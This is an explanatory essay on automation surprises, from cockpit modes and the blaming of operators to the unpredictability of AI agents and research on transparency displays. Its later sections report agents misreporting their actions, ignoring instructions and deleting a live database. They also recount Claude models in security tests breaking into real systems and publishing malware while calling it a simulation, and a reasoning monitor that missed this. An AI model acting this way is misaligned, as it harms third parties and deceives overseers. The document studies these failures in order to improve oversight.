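Clarke (2024) points out in *Bayesian inference and aviation accident probability* that evidence is hard to find for the common belief in aviation that human error causes about 80% of aircraft accidents. People usually use "human error" to mean the pilot's error, although a designer's choice of a confusing display is also a human error.

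*Models of Automation surprise* used the Dutch survey to test a version of the operator explanation, a model of complacency by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey. The paper predicted that if pilots are surprised because they trust automation too much, a surprise should reduce their trust, an alarm or a colleague should usually alert them to the problem, and they should name excessive trust as a cause. The results seemed to contradict all three predictions. Some 59% of the pilots said their trust had not changed, 89% had noticed the problem themselves, and only 12% of the reasons they gave were excessive trust or complacency.

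None of these tests is decisive. A pilot who has seen a system work thousands of times may reasonably go on trusting it after one surprise. Pilots can report only the surprises that somebody noticed, and the survey relied on the surprised pilots' own accounts. Excessive trust came up 38 times, which is 12% of the 315 reasons the pilots gave but 21% of the 180 events.

Pilots most often cited a system malfunction, doing so for 63% of events. *Models of Automation surprise* treats this as a sign that pilots had not understood the system, since aircraft systems are so reliable. That interpretation may often be right, but it counts the pilots' most common answer as evidence for the rival model, and the survey had no maintenance records to show whether the systems had malfunctioned.

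The accident data give better support to the coordination view. The working group found that accidents with manual handling errors often also involved a difficult transition from automatic control, poor understanding of the automation, or automation whose behaviour was not apparent to the pilots. Reviewers could therefore cite many of the same accidents to blame either the pilots or the automation. The pattern is suggestive at best because it rests on only 26 accidents, and it can include only what the original investigators chose to record.

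Persistent errors are also evidence against blaming individuals. *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction* (Strauch, 2017) reviewed transportation accidents in which operators made identical automation-related errors over 30 years. Strauch attributes the errors to a combination of systems with more functions than operators need, interfaces that can hide what is going on, and training too short to make up for these problems. Operators have to learn the rest on the job, and many never do. The unneeded functions give some support to the "too much automation" view, though Strauch proposes matching automation and training to what operators can be expected to know.

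### Hindsight and the nearest human

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it. This hindsight bias affects investigators and juries as well as newspaper readers.

Unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is not at the right speed, height or configuration when it should be, are a good example. Airlines generally require the crew to abandon the landing and go around. In the cockpit observations that the working group used, crews did so in only 3% of unstabilised approaches. 87% ended in a landing within all limits, and 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, for instance by touching down slightly long. Almost all the crews who went around exceeded a limit as well. Nearly every crew continues and nearly all of them land safely, so continuing is not evidence that a crew that crashed was unusually careless, even though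 the decision looks reckless afterwards. It may still be a bad decision, because the rare bad outcome is so severe.

Operators may also be blamed because of their position in the system, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the machine's reputation.

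One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, but the control room had no direct indication of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading instrument readings, and managers had put off dealing with equipment that had been causing trouble for weeks.

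Elish argues that the rules for approving autopilots encourage the same result. Under these rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be found to have malfunctioned, because no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had delivered a dose, and inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed in the first days after a sudden, highly publicised accident. The cases fit this inference, but Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show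 how often blame is misplaced.

There is a good case for holding trained operators responsible. Pilots accept a licence, a salary and considerable authority on the understanding that they will watch over the flight, and American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Pilots want that authority, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, insists in its position paper *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy* that pilots must be able to override or disengage any such system instantly. A clear rule about who is in charge also avoids arguments in an emergency. Some conduct, such as the Uber operator in Tempe watching a television show, is hard to blame on the system's design. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to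 society in the same way.

But IFALPA attaches conditions to the authority it claims for pilots, including clear indications, intuitive controls and thorough training. It is fair to hold operators responsible to the extent that they had the means to exercise that responsibility. The captain of the first 737 MAX to crash was in command of his aircraft, but nobody had told him that MCAS existed. Even when an operator deserves blame, blaming them doesn't explain why a capable person made the mistake or show whether the next operator will repeat it.

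Blame can also reduce the information available to measure the problem. The working group had trouble obtaining pilots' confidential safety reports because some airlines had become reluctant to share them after such reports were used in a civil lawsuit following an accident. Manufacturers told the group that fear of product liability sometimes discouraged them from releasing data about weaknesses in their designs.

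## Predicting AI systems that learn from data

Investigators can usually find out which rule an automated system was following, even when the manufacturer is slow to share its data. For example, the Dutch Safety Board identified the three conditions that put the autothrottle of Flight 1951 into retard flare mode. A system built by machine learning has no such rules to look up. Its developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the training adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the outputs score well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to produce text this way.

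Much of the account of cockpit surprises still applies to learned systems, since their users also depend on a mental model and on feedback. The idea of modes applies less well, because no manual can list a learned system's states and what each one does.

### Behaviour that nobody can list

An analyst can write down a simple autopilot's states and have a computer search them all, but a language model accepts any text, so nobody can test every case. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that even a slight change to a prompt, the instruction a user types, can change the output unexpectedly.

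The same instruction can also produce different results when repeated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this on AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, running code or changing a customer's booking. They gave two sets of tasks to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, but small differences in how servers do the arithmetic remained.

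Consistency on each task was scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and three times out of five, 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed at a task they had completed on another run. Many were also sensitive to changes in an instruction's wording that kept its meaning, although most coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out.

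The overall reliability score rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy improved faster. The study covers just two sets of tasks, and the customer-service set showed more progress than the general one. Still, the result matters for anyone trying to form a mental model of an agent, because seeing it complete a task once doesn't show that it will do so again. By contrast, a pilot who learns that the autothrottle releases the levers at 64 knots can rely on that at every take-off.

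### What people infer from a few answers

Since people cannot look up a learned system's rules, they generalise from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisation. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

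Vafa and colleagues showed that a more capable model can do worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users know this. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users see it succeed at the hardest subject and trust it with all three. If they ask equal numbers of questions on each subject, the second model gets a third of them wrong. The first model gets none wrong because its users ask it only about arithmetic.

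To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the participants' answers and used it to estimate what people would believe. They then scored eight models on each question with the formula *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*). Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, *b* is the estimated belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user with a given α should rely on the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

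GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the highest average score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). The 99% threshold gives wrong answers so much weight that the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong, so GPT-4's mistakes were the hardest to foresee. But the best score at that threshold was 0.392, so the difference is small, and it depends on estimated beliefs. The participants had also seen just one answer from an unnamed model, and all eight models are now obsolete.

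In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone interested only in the money would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so these bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of the examples. Expectations therefore fell with the tool's success rate, but by much less. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have bid cautiously partly because they doubted their own skill.

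Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. The average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. They suggest that a tool can be unlike a person and still be easy to learn. A calculator can't hold a conversation, for example, but its users know exactly what it is good for. In the experiment, the diagrams came in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to see. Users have less of a pattern to learn when an agent's results vary from run to run.

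People can also misjudge how much a system will help. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI assistance to save 68.5 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no measurable difference on easy ones.

### Explanations and confidence

Unlike an autopilot, a language model can give reasons for its answers. If those reasons reflect how the model works, reading them should help people predict its next answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 participants. Each saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer also shown.

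With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Guessing would have given about 50%. The increase amounts to about 14 more correct predictions over the 700 follow-up questions, which is small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. They could mislead when they were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help users anticipate a model's behaviour, but in their results the explanations increased confidence much more than accuracy. An operator who is more confident but hardly more accurate sees less reason to check.

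The benefit of explanations may depend on the task. Limpijankit and colleagues found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations could hide an answer's factual errors from the people evaluating it. People may never discover such errors, whereas pilots eventually discover a misunderstanding from how the aircraft behaves.

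### When an update changes the system

The 737-300 pilots Sarter and Woods studied had trouble with three versions of the same software, but each version had fixed rules that a pilot could learn. An update to a system trained on data may change its behaviour in ways its developers cannot fully list. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the resulting difficulty "update opacity" and describes it as most acute for users who already know the system well and trust it. These users have learned when to accept or reject its output, and the update can make that knowledge wrong.

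An update can let more errors get past the user even if it makes the system more accurate. In an invented example, a system fails on 20 of 100 kinds of case, and an experienced user knows all 20 and checks them. After an update it fails on only ten, but five of those are new. The user keeps checking the old 20, so he catches the five old kinds of failure that remain but misses the five new ones, whereas he missed none before the update.

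*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* cites earlier research in which the joint performance of people and systems dropped substantially after updates, then eventually returned to its previous level as users adjusted. Users can adjust only if they notice the new errors, which they may not be looking for. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling users about an update can help to repair trust after a failure. Such a notice gives users a reason to check the system again, but it does not identify the new errors.

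### Agents that work unattended

With a single answer, the user can at least read it before acting on it. An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts on the discussion site Reddit for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. This is close to the definition of an automation surprise. They found 6,623 such reports, of which the commonest kinds were:

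| What the agent did | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more resources than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

The shares do not measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues therefore also asked 73 experienced users to judge written examples of each kind of failure. Users tended to expect more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, on a scale from −1 to +1. They rated bypassing a security control among the most serious failures and the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about examples, though. People who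 had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who merely thought it plausible, but they could only report failures they had noticed.

The study also casts doubt on surveys that rely on memory, such as the Dutch survey of pilots. When the 73 users had to recall a failure unprompted, they mentioned only 14 of the 23 kinds. After they read examples, every kind was reported by at least one of them. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had encountered it, but nobody had brought it up unprompted.

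Some failures have had immediate consequences because the agent had broad permissions and so was, in Dekker and Woods's terms, strong as well as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

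The best-documented cases of late detection come from security tests of Anthropic's Claude AI models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail.

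In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional organisation's computers. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models ran without their usual safeguards, which is standard for such tests, and worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part.

The three models that Anthropic studied in detail went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It later realised the mistake and stopped, though in most replays it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real company's database. In its written reasoning, the model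 kept describing all this as a simulation.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier part of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified about 1% of them as such. The information was available, but the model interpreted it to fit what it was already doing, much as a crew can interpret an instrument reading to fit a false expectation.

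A false belief only partly explained the model's behavior. When Anthropic replayed part of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility far more often in its reasoning but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that a system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

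In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it saw the incidents as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Like the automation in the cockpit cases, the models started from false information, could act on it, and gave people little indication that anything was wrong. But the models also kept working from a mistaken picture of the situation, as the crews had, and nobody was supervising them. The pilots of Flight 1951 had about 90 seconds between the loss of thrust and the stall warning. Anthropic found one of its incidents, from January 2026, in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. These incidents were not cascades in the sense used for aircraft, because no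 person was there to be surprised and make a correction that could go wrong. They show what an agent can do without supervision, but not how well a person watching would have coped.

Automated monitoring might have helped. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents, those designed to block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's claim that everything was simulated.

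Anthropic was investigating its own products and used language models to grade many of the results, although it has given the evaluation organisation METR access for an independent investigation. In the tests, the models were told to attack something, which ordinary users do not ask them to do. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe. But a configuration mistake cannot explain every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

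### Asking the system what it will do

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) complained of "strong silent automation" and said nothing was worse than a smart machine that could not report what it was doing, why, or when it would finish. A language model can answer those questions, which is a serious argument that learned systems could be easier to supervise than autopilots, since an operator can ask what the system will do next. The argument depends on whether the answers match what the system then does.

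In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. They ran nine tests on nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, for each of many school and university subjects. They asked the model to predict its rate for each subject, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they were no guide to it.

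| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

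The models seemed to describe how AI systems usually behave, with no special knowledge of themselves. Their answers resemble the 737 crews' callouts of modes the crews had not checked. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller ones. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before the training.

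In these tests, the model had to give rates across many situations, whereas an operator usually wants to know the next step in one task. In the tests with long tasks, the model was shown only the starting point, and its later actions may have depended on events it could not foresee. Blandfort and Pawar's results are therefore strong evidence against trusting a model's general assurances about its behavior, but weaker evidence against asking an agent for its immediate plan.

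Agents can sometimes judge their own work usefully once they have finished. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, and found that recent models' average confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without showing its user which tasks to check, for example if it succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence. Recent models' confidence had generally become better at distinguishing successes from failures in customer service tasks, but not in the more general tasks. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and human experts' ratings of difficulty showed which predictions were likely to be right better than the models' own ratings did.

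Anthropic's replays most closely resemble an operator interrupting an agent at work. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The answers depended on the wording of the question. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its reply was a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took this back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

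The answers also depended on when the question was asked. Shortly after the model decided to publish the malicious software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By the time it published the software, more than a thousand actions later, almost none did. A supervisor who waited until just before publication to ask would probably have missed the earlier warning and been reassured instead.

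## Making automated behaviour easier to predict

An airline crew has to work out what the autopilot is about to do from its rules and displays, whereas the supervisor of an AI agent can at least ask the agent, even if the answer is unreliable. Designers can help crews by simplifying the rules, improving the displays and making it easier to correct the automation after a surprise. Airlines can train pilots to notice problems sooner and to recover from them. Researchers have tested some displays and some training in experiments, but the evidence for the other remedies comes mostly from accidents and from what pilots and instructors report.

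### Simpler logic

Removing a mode also removes every transition into and out of it. A system with *n* modes can have up to *n*(*n* − 1) transitions between them, so cutting an airliner's modes by 40%, from 25 to 15, would cut the possible transitions by 65%, from 600 to 210. Real autopilots allow only some of these transitions, and pilots have to know which ones.

Woods and Sarter give indirect mode changes very high priority because these changes cause so many of the breakdowns between pilots and automation. They want designers to simplify them and bring them closer to what pilots already expect. Boeing did something similar when it redesigned MCAS to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.

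Cockpits become complicated without anyone intending it, because manufacturers sell the same aircraft to airlines with different routes and preferences, and the options accumulate. Not every pilot or airline uses every mode, and airlines differ over which ones count as "basic". Some designers told Woods and Sarter that they had only provided what the customer asked for, and others that they had to stay compatible with an earlier design. Compatibility can also add automation, as when Boeing created MCAS partly to make the 737 MAX handle like its predecessor. Removing modes would require competing companies to agree on which ones are essential, and in 1998 they did not use the same names for modes with the same purpose.

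Some airlines tell their pilots not to use a troublesome mode. The pilots then have less to learn for ordinary flights, but the aircraft can still enter the mode through an indirect mode change or a wrong selection. Only the manufacturer can remove the mode, but a simple repair can cause a new mismatch, as happened with the MD-88's altitude capture, so designers need to check the new logic with a method such as model checking.

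### Displays that show what happens next

Better feedback can compensate for some of the complexity that remains. Woods and Sarter doubt that minor changes to the flight mode annunciator would help much. They set three requirements for new displays:

- A display should draw attention to events and transitions, such as a mode change, as well as showing the current state.
- It should show what ought to happen next, and when.
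- Pilots should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate pieces of data.

The moving map in a modern cockpit shows the pilot where the aircraft will turn and whether it is leaving its planned route. A similar picture of the descent is harder to design, because descent also depends on speed and time. Woods and Sarter expected such a display to need some kind of side view. On the MD-88, a side view that predicted the aircraft's path could have shown it continuing through 5,000 feet.

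Some 737s now have a side view on the navigation display. *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator experiment in which NASA researchers tested 19 airline first officers in one of these cockpits. In one test, air traffic control slowed the aircraft at the start of its descent, making it very hard to reach the next waypoint at the required altitude. Pilots who noticed the problem tended to spend more time looking at the navigation display. In a similar test with a tighter speed limit, the pilots who noticed the problem divided their attention more evenly between that display and the main flight display. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are only weak evidence that the side view helped.

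The same experiment shows why designers need to test their ideas about displays. Instructors at the airline suspected that the flight director's steering guidance held the monitoring pilot's attention during the final approach. They expected pilots to look around more with it switched off. Instead, the pilots looked at the main flight display 49% of the time with the flight director off and 41% with it on. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

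Recent advice is similar to Woods and Sarter's. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists 14 design guidelines for automation and AI. One is that displays should show the current mode, its goals and the conditions under which the system will leave it. Another is that users should be able to predict what the system will do and how its behaviour may change over time, which matters for AI systems that receive updates.

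A third guideline, for systems that can be wrong without detecting it, is to show the system's interpretation next to other information about the world so that a person can notice a mismatch. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, this could have meant showing the left altimeter's reading of −8 feet beside the right altimeter's reading, and marking which one the autothrottle was using.

Jalaeian and colleagues based the guidelines on 120 articles. They revised the guidelines after two groups of practitioners, the first of eight people and the second of 13, had used them to evaluate technologies. The practitioners' comments made the guidelines easier to apply, but nobody has yet shown that systems designed with them cause fewer surprises. The guidelines agree with the advice from 1998 and draw on much of the same research, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

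In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies. For ships that sail without a crew, they recommend showing the operator on shore how close another ship will pass, when, and which collision rule the automation is applying. The operator could then see on one chart what the automation will do next and why, but this too is a proposal.

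### Warnings that grow with the problem

An autopilot that is compensating for a fault needs to give the crew some sign before it reaches its limit. Woods and Sarter want the crew to know when the automation is having trouble, taking extreme action, approaching the end of its authority, or competing with a pilot for the same control surface. The last warning would have applied at Nagoya, where the pilot and the autopilot were moving different parts of the tail against each other.

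A simple alarm goes off when a quantity crosses a fixed threshold, which can be too early or too late. Suppose an autopilot can apply at most ten units of correction and an alarm sounds at eight.

| What the fault does | When the alarm sounds | Time left before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.1 units a minute | After 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Grows by 20 units a minute | After 24 seconds | 6 seconds |
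| Stays at 8.5 units | Immediately | The autopilot never reaches the limit |

Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. A lower threshold would give more warning of the fast fault, but the alarm would also sound even earlier for the slow fault and more often in rough air.

A better warning would account for how fast the correction is growing. If the autopilot is applying a correction *c*, its limit is *L*, and the correction is growing at a rate *r*, it will reach the limit in (*L* − *c*)/*r*. A warning set to sound two minutes before the limit would sound after 98 minutes for the slow fault. For the fast fault, it would sound as soon as the system had measured the trend, at most 30 seconds before the limit. The steady fault would not trigger the warning, but the crew should still be able to see that the autopilot has little correction left for a sudden gust.

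Woods and Sarter recommend that such feedback escalate in stages. For example, a bar on the display could lengthen as the correction grew, change colour when the limit was ten minutes away, and sound a chime when it was two minutes away. The hard part is measuring the trend, because the correction rises and falls constantly in turbulence. A system that reacts quickly will raise false alarms, and one that averages over a longer period will warn late.

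Feedback can also be excessive. An alarm that sounded whenever the automation trimmed the aircraft would go off often during normal operation, so Airbus silenced its trim horn while the autopilot was in command. The horn would have been more useful if it had sounded only for unusual amounts of trim or when a pilot was pushing against the trim. Woods and Sarter also warn against adding a new alarm after each accident, because this gives pilots more signals to sort through when they are busiest. They expect designers to decide how strong, early and detailed a warning should be by testing prototypes with crews, but they do not report a test of graded warnings themselves.

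Jalaeian and colleagues rank what technology can do by how assertive it is, from displaying information, through highlighting it, recommending an action and interrupting the user, to taking control. They advise using no more assertiveness than necessary, because a forceful message that is wrong can do a lot of damage. But a purely visual warning may be too mild when someone has only seconds to respond, since drivers take over faster when a warning includes sound or vibration.

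### Experiments on transparency

Researchers call a system transparent if its operator can see what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Many experiments divide this information into three levels. For a robot that accompanies soldiers, the first level might show the operator the robot's remaining resources. The second might add its priorities, and the third a forecast of how its plan will affect those resources, including how uncertain the forecast is.

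van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 such experiments, more than half of them on military tasks. The most consistent benefit was in tasks where people judged a system's proposals, such as which drone to send on a mission. With more information, participants accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones. Nine of the 17 experiments measured participants' awareness of the situation. Some found an improvement and others no effect. Response times varied too. People started evasive manoeuvres sooner in one drone task, but took longer to judge proposed plans in another.

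The review covers three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson that produced conflicting results with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, information about the automation appeared next to the plant components it was controlling, and operators could also get spoken messages. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. They rated their own awareness higher only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

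In the third experiment, a single system ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The operators were no better at reaching their goals, noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks. The new displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant or reassured them. But the automation had changed along with the displays, so the three experiments cannot separate their effects.

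van de Merwe and colleagues see a promising trend, but it rests on uneven evidence. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 people to 176. Researchers also measured awareness in different ways. In one experiment, a test that asked people about the situation found a benefit, but their ratings of their own awareness did not. All the experiments compared less information with more, so it is hard to tell which information helped.

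In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This does not rule out an effect. Different displays on different tasks can have opposite effects, so the average may also be a poor guide to any one design.

Some later experiments had clearer results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who managed uninhabited vehicles with a more transparent system judged its advice more accurately, reached correct decisions faster and reported less workload. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* found much the same in a similar task. The experiment in Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, was closer to professional work, with 34 navigators supervising a system that steered ships clear of collisions. Transparency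 affected their awareness and performance but not their workload.

The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions at sea. When the instructions explained in advance which features of the situation the aid used, people followed its advice more and performed better. Showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation did not help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found that confidence information did not make people more accurate.

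### Overload and misplaced trust

Operators in a cascade have little time to read extra information. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a system's advice. They were more accurate with the more transparent display, but it did not reduce the effects of the shorter deadline. A display that helps someone choose a plan may therefore not make up for a late warning.

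The evidence that transparency overloads people is weaker. Only two of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found a higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read. Most of the others that measured workload found no change or a reduction, perhaps because the display showed people what they would otherwise have had to work out or remember. The display was part of the task in these experiments, so the results do not show what would happen if every system in a cockpit began displaying explanations of its behaviour.

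Zhang and colleagues propose a system that estimates the operator's workload and uses the estimate to choose what to explain and when. This might prevent overload, but a display that changes by itself would again be hard to predict. An operator who found a reading missing would have to work out whether the situation had changed or the system had only revised its estimate of their workload.

Transparency can also raise trust, and did so in several of these experiments. That is useful only if people trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with a quantity called sensitivity:

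*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of correct advice that people accept, *F* is the share of incorrect advice they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose people accept 80% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. If a persuasive display raises these shares to 90% and 57%, people trust the system more, but *d′* stays at 1.1 because they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the display raises only the share of correct advice they accept, to 90%, *d′* rises to 1.5.

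In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, sensitivity rose along with trust, so the extra trust was not simply misplaced. Pharmer and colleagues' result is harder to interpret, because following an aid more often improves performance as long as the aid is usually right. GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate, so we cannot assume the benefit extends to language models.

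Warning people about misplaced trust may not help much either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully if their trust was inappropriate. They judged the advice no more accurately than participants who received no such message.

### Correcting the automation without taking over

An operator who understands what the automation is about to do may still have no good way to change it. Many systems only let the operator leave the automation alone or take over the whole task. Woods and Sarter liken this to a colleague who says "either you do it or I'll do it". Either the system works without the benefit of what the operator knows, or the operator has to handle a worsening situation without the system's help.

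Woods and Sarter want operators to be able to control part of a problem in detail, or to make a broad correction and let the system work out the rest. Airliners already allow some of this. A pilot who sees a storm through the window can dial in a heading to avoid it while the automation continues to manage speed and altitude.

Each way of sharing work between the operator and the automation can become another mode. On Asiana Flight 214, the pilot flew by hand, believing that the autothrottle was holding the speed. A system with many forms of partial control may therefore be easy to redirect but hard to predict. Designers can reduce this conflict by making it obvious who controls what and by making each mode easy to leave. The crew at Nagoya knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but they had to select two new modes to leave it.

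Jalaeian and colleagues say that users must always be able to take full control. They add that people need enough time to do this, so employers should not give operators so much other work that they have to depend on the automation. For crewless ships, Zhang and colleagues find that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when someone on shore may have to switch from supervising a ship to steering it.

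Giving operators full control also has drawbacks. On US Airways Flight 1549, automatic protection against too high an angle of attack helped the captain ditch the aircraft. A pilot who could instantly switch off every such protection could also do so by mistake. The right amount of authority probably depends on how reliable the protection is and how much harm it can do if its sensors are wrong. The arguments for easier redirection come from experience in several industries, and experiments comparing partial correction with a full takeover would strengthen them.

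### Training for surprises

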